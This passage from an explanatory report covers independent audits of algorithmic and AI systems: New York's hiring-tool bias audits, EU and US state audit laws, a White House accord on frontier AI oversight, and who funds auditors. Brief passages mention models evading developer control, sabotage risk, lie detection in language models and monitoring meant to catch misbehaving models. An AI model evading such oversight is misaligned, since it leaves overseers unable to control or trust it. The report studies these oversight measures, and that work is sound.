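Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.8. If the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown, the women's selection rate could be between 27% and 60%. Dividing by the men's rate of 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.2.

By this method, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. That is close to a worst case, since people who decline to state their race are unlikely to all belong to the same group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. But people who withhold this information may differ from those who give it, and better statistical methods cannot recover the missing data.

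An audit may also include no data from the employer that posts it. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, or to use invented test data when there are too few real records. Three quarters of the reports used real records, 16% used test data, and the rest were unclear. In some cases the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. In a large enough sample, random scores produce impact ratios close to 1 regardless of how the tool treats real people.

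Some companies nonetheless presented the results as evidence that their tools were unbiased. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed", including some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published report in which that auditor had failed a tool. Employers also seem to have been lax about renewing audits. Of the 25 reports from 2023 that Gerchick and colleagues found, only 13 had a counterpart from 2024.

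The researchers recommend that the city keep a public archive, require a standard format and stop employers from overwriting old audits. These reforms would cost little and would have saved the researchers most of the hundreds of hours they spent. They would do less about the narrow definition of a covered tool, which industry lobbying helped shape. The city would have to change that definition, or make vendors responsible as well as employers, to learn how many audits are missing.

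### How the city enforced the law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, mainly by responding to complaints. Job applicants are unlikely to complain about a hiring tool they have never heard of. When Gerchick and colleagues published in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. The department especially struggled to spot violations by employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

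According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and identified 17 potential violations where the department had found one. Some of the 17 may not be violations, because the state's auditors faced the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers. But the difference is too large for that uncertainty to explain all of it. The department could have found more problems by examining the same companies more closely.

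The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells the bias audits that the law requires, so stricter enforcement would probably bring it business.

New York's experience is good evidence that requiring companies to publish audits achieves little when they decide for themselves whether the requirement applies and nobody checks. It does not show that mandatory audits fail in general. Nor does it show whether the law reduced discrimination, because nobody measured how covered employers treated applicants before it took effect.

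### Yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to commission an independent audit at least once a year. The European Commission publishes a list of these services, so it is clear which ones must be audited. The audit covers most of the company's duties under the act, including handling users' complaints and reducing risks to elections and children.

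For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. The company must give the auditor access to its data and premises. After the audit, it has a month to say how it will act on the recommendations or justify not acting, and three months to publish the report. It may remove confidential information from the published version. Fines for breaking the act can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

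The first reports came out in late November 2024. EY audited Facebook and Instagram, KPMG audited TikTok, and the consultancy FTI Consulting audited X. Several reports contained negative conclusions, even though the platforms had chosen and paid the auditors. The separate conclusions on each duty are more informative than the overall opinion, because the Commission's auditing rules make the overall opinion negative if even one conclusion is negative. A platform with a minor failing can therefore get the same overall opinion as one with many serious failings.

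Auditors can check some duties easily, such as whether users have a way to appeal when a platform removes a post. Other duties require difficult judgements. Article 35, for instance, requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against serious risks, but does not say how much they must reduce those risks. An auditor can confirm that a platform held meetings and wrote a risk assessment, but would need something like a sock-puppet test or donated data to find out whether teenagers now see less material about self-harm. An auditor who relies only on documents and interviews could approve measures that do not work.

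Before the act became law, *Taming the Few* (2021), by Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, warned that auditors could become captive to the small number of very large companies that hire them. The final act has some protections. An auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, and an auditor may not serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row or sell it other services related to the audit in the year before or after.

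The act leaves out the measures that worked in Gujarat. Platforms choose and pay their own auditors, and nobody routinely re-checks a sample of the findings. However, the Commission can investigate platforms itself, and auditors know that an investigation might contradict their reports.

The Commission's fine against X, the best-known enforcement case so far, did not depend on the audits. The Commission had published its preliminary findings in July 2024, four months before the first audit reports. Audits may still have led platforms to fix problems quietly. To measure that, researchers would need to compare each year's recommendations with what the platform did next, preferably using independent evidence.

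### Outside evaluation under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires an outside body to check only some high-risk AI systems, such as certain biometric tools and products like medical devices that already needed an outside check. It also classes hiring software as high-risk, but lets developers assess for themselves whether their software meets the requirements. A company that sells the same CV screener in New York and Paris might therefore need an independent bias audit only in New York. A 2026 amendment to the act postponed the rules for hiring software from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

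The act has separate rules for general-purpose models that could pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations is in this category. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and reduce serious risks. According to the act's preamble, the testing can be internal or external.

The code of practice that accompanies these rules, published in July 2025, goes further. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test each such model, with two main exceptions. A developer can skip outside testing if it shows that the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. It must then account for the extra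 uncertainty when it assesses the model's risks.

The second exception could be important because few groups can evaluate frontier models. It would be unreasonable to stop a company from releasing a model because every evaluator was busy. But the exception gives developers little reason to help increase the supply of evaluators, and suitable evaluators may not apply if a developer offers poor access or an impossible schedule.

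Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the act, and could try to do so with internal tests alone.

The Commission can also evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model for this purpose. It has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer has no say in who carries out these evaluations, so they address the problem of developers choosing their own auditors better than the code does. But the Commission investigates only when it sees a need, so its powers do not guarantee that anyone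 outside the company will examine a particular model.

### Illinois: audits of the largest developers from 2028

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* builds on earlier laws in California and New York, which require large developers to publish safety information and report incidents but not to hire an auditor.

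According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's guide to the act, the audit duty applies to companies that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The act is about catastrophic risk, so an auditor under it would have no reason to test for bias in hiring. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk must also arise in one of a few ways, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

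The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first meets the criteria if that is later. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, must be free of financial conflicts of interest. In a report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explain any failures, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send them to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

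The act requires each developer to write and follow a safety framework, which sets out when the developer would consider a model dangerous and what it would do about it. The auditor checks only that the framework covers the required subjects and that the developer follows it. A developer that set its danger threshold too high could therefore get a favourable report by following its framework. The audit would still be useful, because an outsider would discover broken promises that the public could not see, such as a test that the developer said it would run and then skipped.

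Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditing has detailed standards, but frontier AI auditing has only early attempts, such as AEF-1, which covers the terms of an evaluation, and the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed. The first auditors under the act will therefore have considerable freedom to decide how much evidence is enough, and developers will be able to choose among those auditors.

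A developer that fails to get the audit, or breaches certain other duties, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can bring a case. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit at their second assurance level would cost $1 million or more, so a developer might save money by skipping its first audit and paying the fine. Few are likely to do so, because the violation would be public and later fines are larger. The penalty is less likely to deter a developer from commissioning a cheap, superficial audit, because the Attorney General would have to prove that the audit fell short of standards that are still unsettled.

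The act also protects employees who disclose violations of it, and bars contracts and company policies that would prevent them from doing so. This could help auditors get candid answers, but because the protection covers disclosures about violations, employees with vaguer concerns might still hesitate to mention them.

AI companies backed the Illinois bill, although they usually complain about regulation. It passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to Governing (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the common framework of the three states' laws as a route to a national standard, which the company calls "reverse federalism". This makes commercial sense, because a company would rather meet similar rules in several states than conflicting ones. Companies may also have supported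 the bill because the audits were more than a year away and the fines were small.

The main objection to state laws is that each new one adds to a patchwork of rules that developers have to follow. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposed any state regulation of AI developers. Illinois's audit requirement could therefore change before the first audit under it, if Congress passes a law that overrides state laws.

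### California: rules for auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI auditing bills on 9 September 2026. According to the governor's office, SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations that can assess AI systems and models, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

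Press accounts leave some doubt about whether California's two laws require anyone to commission an audit. StateScoop refers to the state's "new audit requirements", but the governor's office's description of the laws mentions no obligation for developers to hire an auditor. The same StateScoop article is clearer about Illinois, whose act it says "mandates" annual audits. California's requirements probably apply to auditors and how they work, leaving other laws or the companies to determine when an audit happens. If so, the state's largest AI developers could comply with both laws in 2027 without being audited.

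Rules for auditors are worth having even if developers have no duty to use auditors. Illinois requires its auditors to be competent and independent, but a developer choosing one in 2028 will have little besides reputation to judge by. A California register with real standards would help, and it would let the state remove auditors who mislead the public. Its value will depend on whether California checks the auditors' work, since regular recertification alone did not keep auditors in Gujarat honest.

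Laws that a California governor signs in September normally take effect the following January, but setting up a register and recognising verification organisations will take longer. Until the register and recognised organisations exist, nobody can say how demanding the standards are or how many auditors will meet them.

### The White House accord

Companies have also promised audits without a law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of oversight that the accord asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

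1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

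This structure is sensible and resembles the one banks use to manage risk. The internal team can work quickly and see everything, the outsider has less reason to overlook problems, and the committee has the authority to insist on changes. The warnings that OpenAI executives reportedly dismissed before the Hugging Face attack suggest why a company might need all four, since an auditor who could take the same warnings to an independent committee might have got a different response.

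However, the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic describing it as only "a start" and David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, saying that the companies are "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now, a company that ignored them would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure but would not be fined.

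The September text set no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

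A company's deadline for hiring its auditor falls, awkwardly, a month before its deadline for settling the standards that the auditor will presumably use. This could be an advantage if the auditor helps to show which standards would be too weak, but an auditor who helps to write the standards will find it harder to criticise them later. The auditor also has no deadline for finishing the audit.

The companies are largely free to choose whom they hire. An accounting firm could read a company's procedures and interview managers, or an evaluator like METR could spend months testing whether the monitoring catches misbehaving models. Either might satisfy a promise to engage "an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI already counts its four narrow embedded pilots as fulfilling the promise.

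By early January it should be clear whether all six companies have named an auditor. The quality of the audits will be much harder to judge, because the accord's four layers send the auditor's findings to a committee of the company's own board and, unlike the laws in New York, Illinois and the EU, do not require anything to be published.

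## Fellowships and grants for auditing and open AI work

The six companies that signed the White House accord will presumably pay the auditors they hire. But many of the audits that did most to expose problems were not commissioned by the companies they examined, including *Gender Shades*, which tested systems from Microsoft and IBM, and ProPublica's analysis of Northpointe's COMPAS.

The people who benefit from these audits are unlikely to pay for them. Suppose an audit of a CV screener would cost $50,000 and be worth $2 to each of 100,000 applicants. The total benefit would be four times the cost, but applicants could read the findings without contributing, so none of them would have much reason to pay. The vendor could easily afford the audit but has little reason to fund one that might find faults in its product. If it does pay, it can pick a lenient auditor or keep the report private.

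Foundations, wealthy donors and governments fund some of the audits that nobody else would pay for. With this funding, auditors don't have to rely on money from the companies they examine, although they can become dependent on the funders instead.

### Fellowships, project grants, core support and credits

Mozilla Foundation's *2026 Mozilla Fellows Request for Nominations* offers a $75,000 stipend and a $25,000 project budget to technologists who work inside a host organisation, such as the investigative group Bellingcat. Established people who work independently get a $100,000 stipend and the same project budget. Projects should take about 12 months. A fellow can spend that year on a question no client would pay to have answered, but usually has to find another job when the stipend ends and may take the expertise elsewhere.

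A project grant pays for a particular tool or study. It suits work with a clear end, such as building a browser extension, better than maintenance, because the money tends to run out just as people start using the tool and reporting bugs. The recipient has also promised a specific product and may not be free to drop it when a more important problem turns up.

Core support lets an organisation pay its staff, rent and lawyers and choose its own work. It could send people to investigate an incident next week without first applying for a grant. Core support often lasts several years, but an organisation that depends on one large donor could collapse if the donor does not renew.

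Credits pay for computing or access to a company's models. They can make a large test affordable, but they don't pay salaries, and the company that gave them can withdraw them. Credits from a model developer may be useful only for testing that developer's own models.

Epoch AI, a non-profit that tests models and tracks the AI industry, lists its grants in *Funders*. The largest grants listed come from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. In 2026 they included $2.74 million in March for a public tracker of data centres, $600,000 in July for computing, and $22.7 million in October for general support. Cash for computing is more useful to an auditor than credits of the same value, because the auditor can choose the supplier.

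### Deb Raji and the audit tooling project

In autumn 2020 Deborah Raji, who co-wrote *Actionable Auditing*, began a fellowship at the Algorithmic Justice League, which gave her time to study why audits are hard to carry out. A year later she started working with Mozilla on the same question, and in February 2022, as a Mozilla fellow, she launched the Open Source Audit Tooling project.

Raji argued that auditors worked in isolation, either building their own tools or borrowing general-purpose ones. The borrowed tools could measure how a system behaved but did little to help auditors use the results to get a product changed or recalled. Mozilla planned for the project team to survey existing tools, then consider how to fill the gaps, and finally carry out the most promising idea. Possibilities included a public competition to build audit tools and a permanent hub for tools and datasets.

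The first phase led to the survey of 390 tools, which Raji co-wrote. It found few tools for getting data or pressing for change. Such a catalogue is useful to every auditor, but no single auditor is likely to pay for it.

In September 2022, when the survey's search for tools had just begun, Mozilla Foundation (2022) offered funding for tools, inviting audit projects to apply for up to $50,000 each. The programme officer, Mehan Jayasuriya, said that Raji and Abeba Birhane, another Mozilla fellow, had helped identify audit tools as an underfunded area.

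### Eight projects at up to $50,000

In March 2023, the Mozilla Foundation (2023) announced the eight winners, the second group funded by the Mozilla Technology Fund, which supports open source projects.

| Project | What the team was building | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Harness | Software for testing language models, with new data for judging summaries in several languages | Maintained |
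| AI Forensics | Easier-to-use tools for studying recommendations on TikTok and YouTube | Organisation active |
| Gigbox | A way for gig workers to pool data about the apps that set their pay | Team active, with a tool called FairFare |
| Zeno | Software for exploring where a model fails | Original code retired, replaced by ZenoHub |
| CrossOver | Devices in volunteers' homes that simulate users and record what platforms recommend | Unclear |
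| Countering Tenant Screening | A collection of renters' screening reports, to reveal how the services that landlords use work | Unclear |
| Reward Reports | Documents that compare a system's behaviour over time with its designers' expectations | Unclear |
| AI Risk Checklists | Free lists of risks, based on the AI Incident Database | Unclear |

Mozilla chose well in including four projects, out of eight, that collected data without the audited company's help (AI Forensics, Gigbox, CrossOver and the tenant screening project). Only 42 of the 390 tools in Raji's survey did this. But none of the eight projects was mainly for communicating results or pressing a company to act on them, and the survey found that auditors also lacked tools for that.

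Evaluation Harness is the best maintained of these projects. Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026) released a new version in *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* on 11 May 2026, with contributors from universities and from companies such as Mistral AI. Mozilla's grant contributed little to the software's survival, because the grant was for extra datasets and other contributors have their own reasons to keep the software working.

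AI Forensics had already released most of its tools, but outsiders found the code difficult to use, and much of it lacked proper tests and documentation. It asked for a grant to fix these problems, with particular attention to researchers in poorer countries. Its *About us* page now lists 14 people, including a head of fundraising, and it has published annual reports up to 2025. These signs of activity are weaker evidence that the tools are maintained than a recent software release would be, because an active organisation may still let a particular tool lapse.

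Developers at Carnegie Mellon University built Zeno, which helps people find failures that a model's overall accuracy can hide, such as the accents that a speech transcriber handles badly. The original code page has been frozen since 5 October 2023, seven months after Mozilla announced the grant, and links to a successor called ZenoHub. Replacing a tool with a better one is a reasonable use of a grant, but auditors who built on the old version have to switch or maintain it themselves, as its licence allows.

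### Gigbox and the Colorado drivers

The Gigbox team, the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, is based at Princeton and Penn State universities. WAO's *Worker-led audits in the platform economy* names the 2023 Mozilla grant as its funding and FairFare as its tool. Drivers for apps such as Uber link their job records to FairFare, which estimates the take rate, the share of the passenger's fare that the company keeps. If a passenger pays $p$ and the driver receives $d$, the take rate is

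$$1-\frac{d}{p}$$

For example, if the passenger pays $30 and the driver gets $18, the company keeps 40%. A single driver can calculate this for a few trips but cannot tell whether those trips are typical.

The observatory worked with a drivers' union in Colorado and, over 18 months, collected records of more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers. The average of about 1,700 trips per driver is enough to measure those drivers' take rates precisely. The records are much weaker evidence about all drivers in Colorado, because 45 is a small sample and drivers who join a union's data project may work at different times or places from other drivers.

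Colorado later passed a law requiring ride-hailing companies to tell drivers more about each job and to send data to the state twice a year. The observatory's researchers write in CITP's *Building on Colorado’s Success* that they and their partners influenced the negotiations and the wording of the bill. Union organisers also credited FairFare. Both groups wanted the law, so they are not neutral, but they were close enough to the negotiations to know which evidence came up. If they are right, a grant of at most $50,000 helped create a legally required source of data that other auditors could use, which may prove more valuable than the tool.

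### After the grant ends

Mozilla commissioned an outside evaluation of its fellowships and awards from 2016 to mid-2020. The evaluation found that the programme had helped people in early and mid-career become leaders in their fields, and that some host organisations had changed how they worked after taking in a fellow (Byrd and Rankin, 2021, *Executive Summary*). It also found that the fellowships were often too short for what fellows wanted to achieve. Without help planning their next step, some fellows experienced the end of funding as a "cliff". Some recipients, especially in poorer countries, found the programme too focused on the United States.

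Simply Secure, the research group that carried out the evaluation, wrote in *Reflections on the Mozilla Fellowships and Awards Impact Evaluation* that there are few follow-on grants for people who complete these programmes, and that companies pay and recruit more than non-profits do. A fellowship can therefore train an auditor whom an AI company then hires. The auditor might do good work there, but would no longer be an external auditor of that company.

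Mozilla has since tried to help projects survive after their first grant. Mozilla Foundation says that plenty of money goes to prototypes but little to mature projects that do not yet have a steady income. Mozilla Foundation's *Good tech needs more runway* (2025) announced an incubator that offers mentors and introductions to users and funders. Its first group includes projects on data access and AI accountability. Mozilla Foundation (2025) set aside another $1 million for AI and democracy projects. Ten teams get $50,000 each, and two of them then get a further $250,000 each. Testing several projects before investing more in the best is sensible, but the other eight teams will still face a funding gap when their first grant ends.

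In November 2024 the Mozilla Foundation cut 30% of its staff, about 36 people, and closed its advocacy and global programmes divisions, according to Silicon UK's *Mozilla Foundation Confirms Layoffs, Eliminates Advocacy Division*. Auditors often need campaigners to make a company act on their findings, so closing the advocacy division may reduce the effect of the audits Mozilla still funds.

The fellowships have continued. Mozilla Foundation's *Supporting tech's next leaders* names 11 fellows for 2025, nine of them from outside the United States and Europe, which suggests that Mozilla took the complaint about its American focus seriously. Mozilla planned to appoint up to ten more in June 2026. Auditing AI is one of the 2026 programme's six subjects, which also include privacy and climate justice. Most of the seven host organisations wanted help with something else, such as surveillance or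 quantum computing, so auditing might account for only a small part of the roughly $1 million even if Mozilla filled all ten places.

### Why auditors need open models and data

If a developer publishes a model's weights, any auditor with enough computing power has white-box access without asking permission, and the developer can't revoke it. Another auditor can repeat the test on the same model years later, which is impossible with a closed model once the company has replaced it. Goyal and colleagues could compare lie detection at different levels of access because all four of their language models had published weights.

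With published training data, an auditor can also look for test questions that a model may have memorised, or examine a dataset directly, as the auditors of 80 Million Tiny Images did. Many "open" models come without their training data, so an auditor can study their behaviour but has to guess which data produced it.

An audit of published weights also misses what a company adds when it sells a product, such as hidden instructions, filters and staff who respond to complaints. The strongest models are closed. Researchers can develop a method on an open model and then ask to use it on a closed one, but the large differences between Mistral and Qwen in the lie-detection experiment suggest that the method may not transfer.

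A developer cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so outside scrutiny before an open release is especially valuable. METR's *Updates* includes an October 2025 summary of METR's recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for gpt-oss, an open-weight model, and of OpenAI's response.

The grants described here have mainly funded work that makes open models more useful to auditors, rather than model training. The multilingual data for Evaluation Harness is one example, and Epoch AI's public data centre tracker lets outsiders check claims about computing power. Mozilla's fellowships cover community-owned datasets and small language models. Fellows keep the copyright in their work but must release their code and any non-confidential content under open licences, so other auditors can continue a project after a fellow leaves. A budget of $25,000 could produce a useful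 dataset but would cover little of the cost of training a large model.

Mozilla also lists improving open source AI among its new initiatives. It presents this as a choice between letting "Big AI" shape the internet and building something "open and decentralized". Because Mozilla makes AI tools for software developers, its interest in the success of open AI is practical as well as principled.

### Larger funders

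METR's funding is much larger than Mozilla's grants. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million, part of $38 million that a group of donors gave to METR and the research institute RAND for testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities. On 14 August 2026, METR reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It plans to use the money to study what AI agents can do on their own, test companies' monitoring systems and investigate incidents, among other work. Donors may pay these commitments over several years, so $71 million is not METR's annual budget.

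METR's named supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and people from the trading firm Jane Street. METR also receives public money through funding from the UK AI Security Institute and a small part of its income that it earns by giving technical help to the European AI Office. Public money does not depend on a donor's enthusiasm, but a government can change its priorities, and one that wants AI companies to invest in its country might be reluctant to upset them.

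AI companies contribute in kind. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given METR access to their models and free use of them. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of model use for the Hugging Face investigation, as much as Mozilla could have given its eight audit projects combined.

MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced a broader five-year programme by ten foundations, including Mozilla's. Member foundations also make their own grants in support of the coalition, as MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* explains. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes the first awards from the coalition's shared fund, made in May 2026. Ten organisations, such as the AI Now Institute and the Pulitzer Center, received $500,000 each, $3 million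 went to a project to give communities a say in how people build and use AI, and $10 million was for an open call. Several of the grants concern accountability, but none of the published descriptions mentions auditing or testing a system, so it would be a mistake to treat the $500 million as a fund for auditors.

Funding is scarcer in Europe. The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* reports that the fund gave out €2.4 million in new funding in 2025 and received a record 325 proposals. That is about €7,400 per proposal.

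| Funding | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments to METR | About $71 million | Six months to August 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving's general support for Epoch AI | $22.7 million | October 2026 |
| Audacious Project's support for METR | About $17 million | October 2024 |
| Humanity AI's first 12 recipients | $8 million | May 2026 |
| European AI & Society Fund's new grants | €2.4 million | 2025 |
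| Mozilla Technology Fund, all 23 teams | $1.13 million | 2022 to 2024 |
| Mozilla's eight audit tool projects | Up to $400,000 | 2023 |

The commitments to METR would fund 1,420 grants of $50,000 and are about 63 times what the Mozilla Technology Fund gave out in three years. METR has to compete with AI companies for staff, so the comparison does not show that it has too much money. A $50,000 grant would cover one person for eight months at the stipend Mozilla pays a fellow in a host organisation.

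The table does not list every funder, and it mixes evaluators with groups that do very different work. But the gap between the largest and smallest amounts is wide enough to affect which systems get outside scrutiny. A researcher studying why a screening service keeps rejecting tenants may have one small grant and no prospect of another, while an evaluator studying whether frontier models could escape human control can now plan several years of work.

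### The dispute over effective altruist donors

Donors associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, have paid for much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI. By September 2026, companies and the White House were discussing who should check frontier AI. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics had singled out people at METR and other evaluators for their ties to the movement and to the companies they would be checking. Some White House officials and AI executives shared the concern about ties to companies.

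One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left for METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at a developer are well suited to evaluating its models.

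There is also some evidence of ties to the effective altruism movement. METR's *Holden Karnofsky* records that Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, was once an unpaid adviser to METR but is no longer affiliated with it. METR's supporters include Longview Philanthropy and the German group Effektiv Spenden, both closely associated with the movement. METR's published list of supporters does not name Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete. It also gives no amounts, so readers cannot tell whether most of the money comes from the movement's donors or from foundations unconnected to it.

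The critics are concerned about two influences that would bias an evaluator in opposite directions. Friendship with a company's staff might make evaluators lenient, while donors who fear a catastrophe might reward them for exaggerating the danger. Refusing company money helps with the first but not the second.

METR has tightened its rules on donations. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, though not from senior decision-makers, and only if such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Barnes also acknowledged that free model access, which METR still receives, created a conflicting incentive. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by an employee of a frontier AI company or at an employee's direction. METR probably loses some willing donors as a result, but the rule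 closes an obvious route for indirect influence.

METR's findings also offer some defence against the charge of exaggeration. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low. It also ran a randomised trial which found that experienced open source programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. An organisation trying to make AI look as powerful as possible would have had little reason to publish that result.

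Donors can influence an evaluator more subtly, by choosing which questions to fund. Even if every METR report were accurate, the public might still hear far more about runaway AI agents than about hiring software. Commercial evaluators such as Booz Allen, a contractor that tests AI, depend on their clients rather than on these donors. The best safeguard is probably to have evaluators with different funding sources examine the same claims. METR could also help by publishing how much it receives from each of its largest donors.

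### Do the grants work?

Most of the evidence comes from people who gave or received the money. *Overall MTF Impact Statistics* (Jayasuriya, 2024) shows that four of the five project teams (80%) in the Mozilla Technology Fund's first group reported more contributors, more users and better prospects of lasting. The teams were judging their own projects and had reason to please a funder they might need again. Only two of the five reported that more software had come to depend on theirs, which is harder to achieve and easier for outsiders to check.

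According to Jayasuriya (2024), in *Impact Story*, Mozilla used the fund to give Tracking Exposed $50,000 for software to monitor what TikTok recommends and suppresses. The project later became AI Forensics. In March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the team reported that TikTok was blocking 95% of content for users in Russia. A later report found that pro-war videos had come to dominate TikTok there. American senators cited the team's work in a letter to TikTok's chief executive, and the team says its reports forced TikTok to fix its policy.

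The findings were valuable, and they drew press coverage and the senators' letter. The grant's contribution is less certain. Mozilla welcomed its first group of projects around the time the first report came out, and Tracking Exposed had been developing similar methods since 2016, so the team might have published that report without the grant. The grant probably contributed more to later reports. TikTok was also under pressure from governments and journalists, so it might have changed its policy anyway. This account also comes from Jayasuriya, who ran the fund.

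The outside evaluation of Mozilla's fellowships is better evidence, since it drew on 84 survey responses and 47 anonymous interviews and reported plenty of criticism. But the evaluator, Simply Secure, was not fully independent of Mozilla. It had worked with Mozilla before, including on *YouTube Regrets*, and its executive director had mentored a Mozilla fellow. The evaluation also ended before the audit tooling project began. Byrd and Rankin report that inconsistent record-keeping made it hard for Mozilla to learn from its programmes, and that the most important effects emerge slowly and are hard to measure. Simply Secure found that every funder struggles to define impact.

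Funders could learn more by following the applicants they reject. If a fund ranks its applicants and has money for the top eight, the ninth is probably almost as good as the eighth. Three years later, researchers could compare projects just above the cutoff with those just below it, checking how many were still maintained and how many had been used in an audit. One small fund would have too few applicants to do this alone. If about half the projects in each group survived, comparing eight winners with eight near misses would give a margin of error of nearly 50 percentage points. With 200 in each group, it would be about 10 points. Several funders would have to pool their records over some years, and they would need the rejected applicants' permission to keep in touch.
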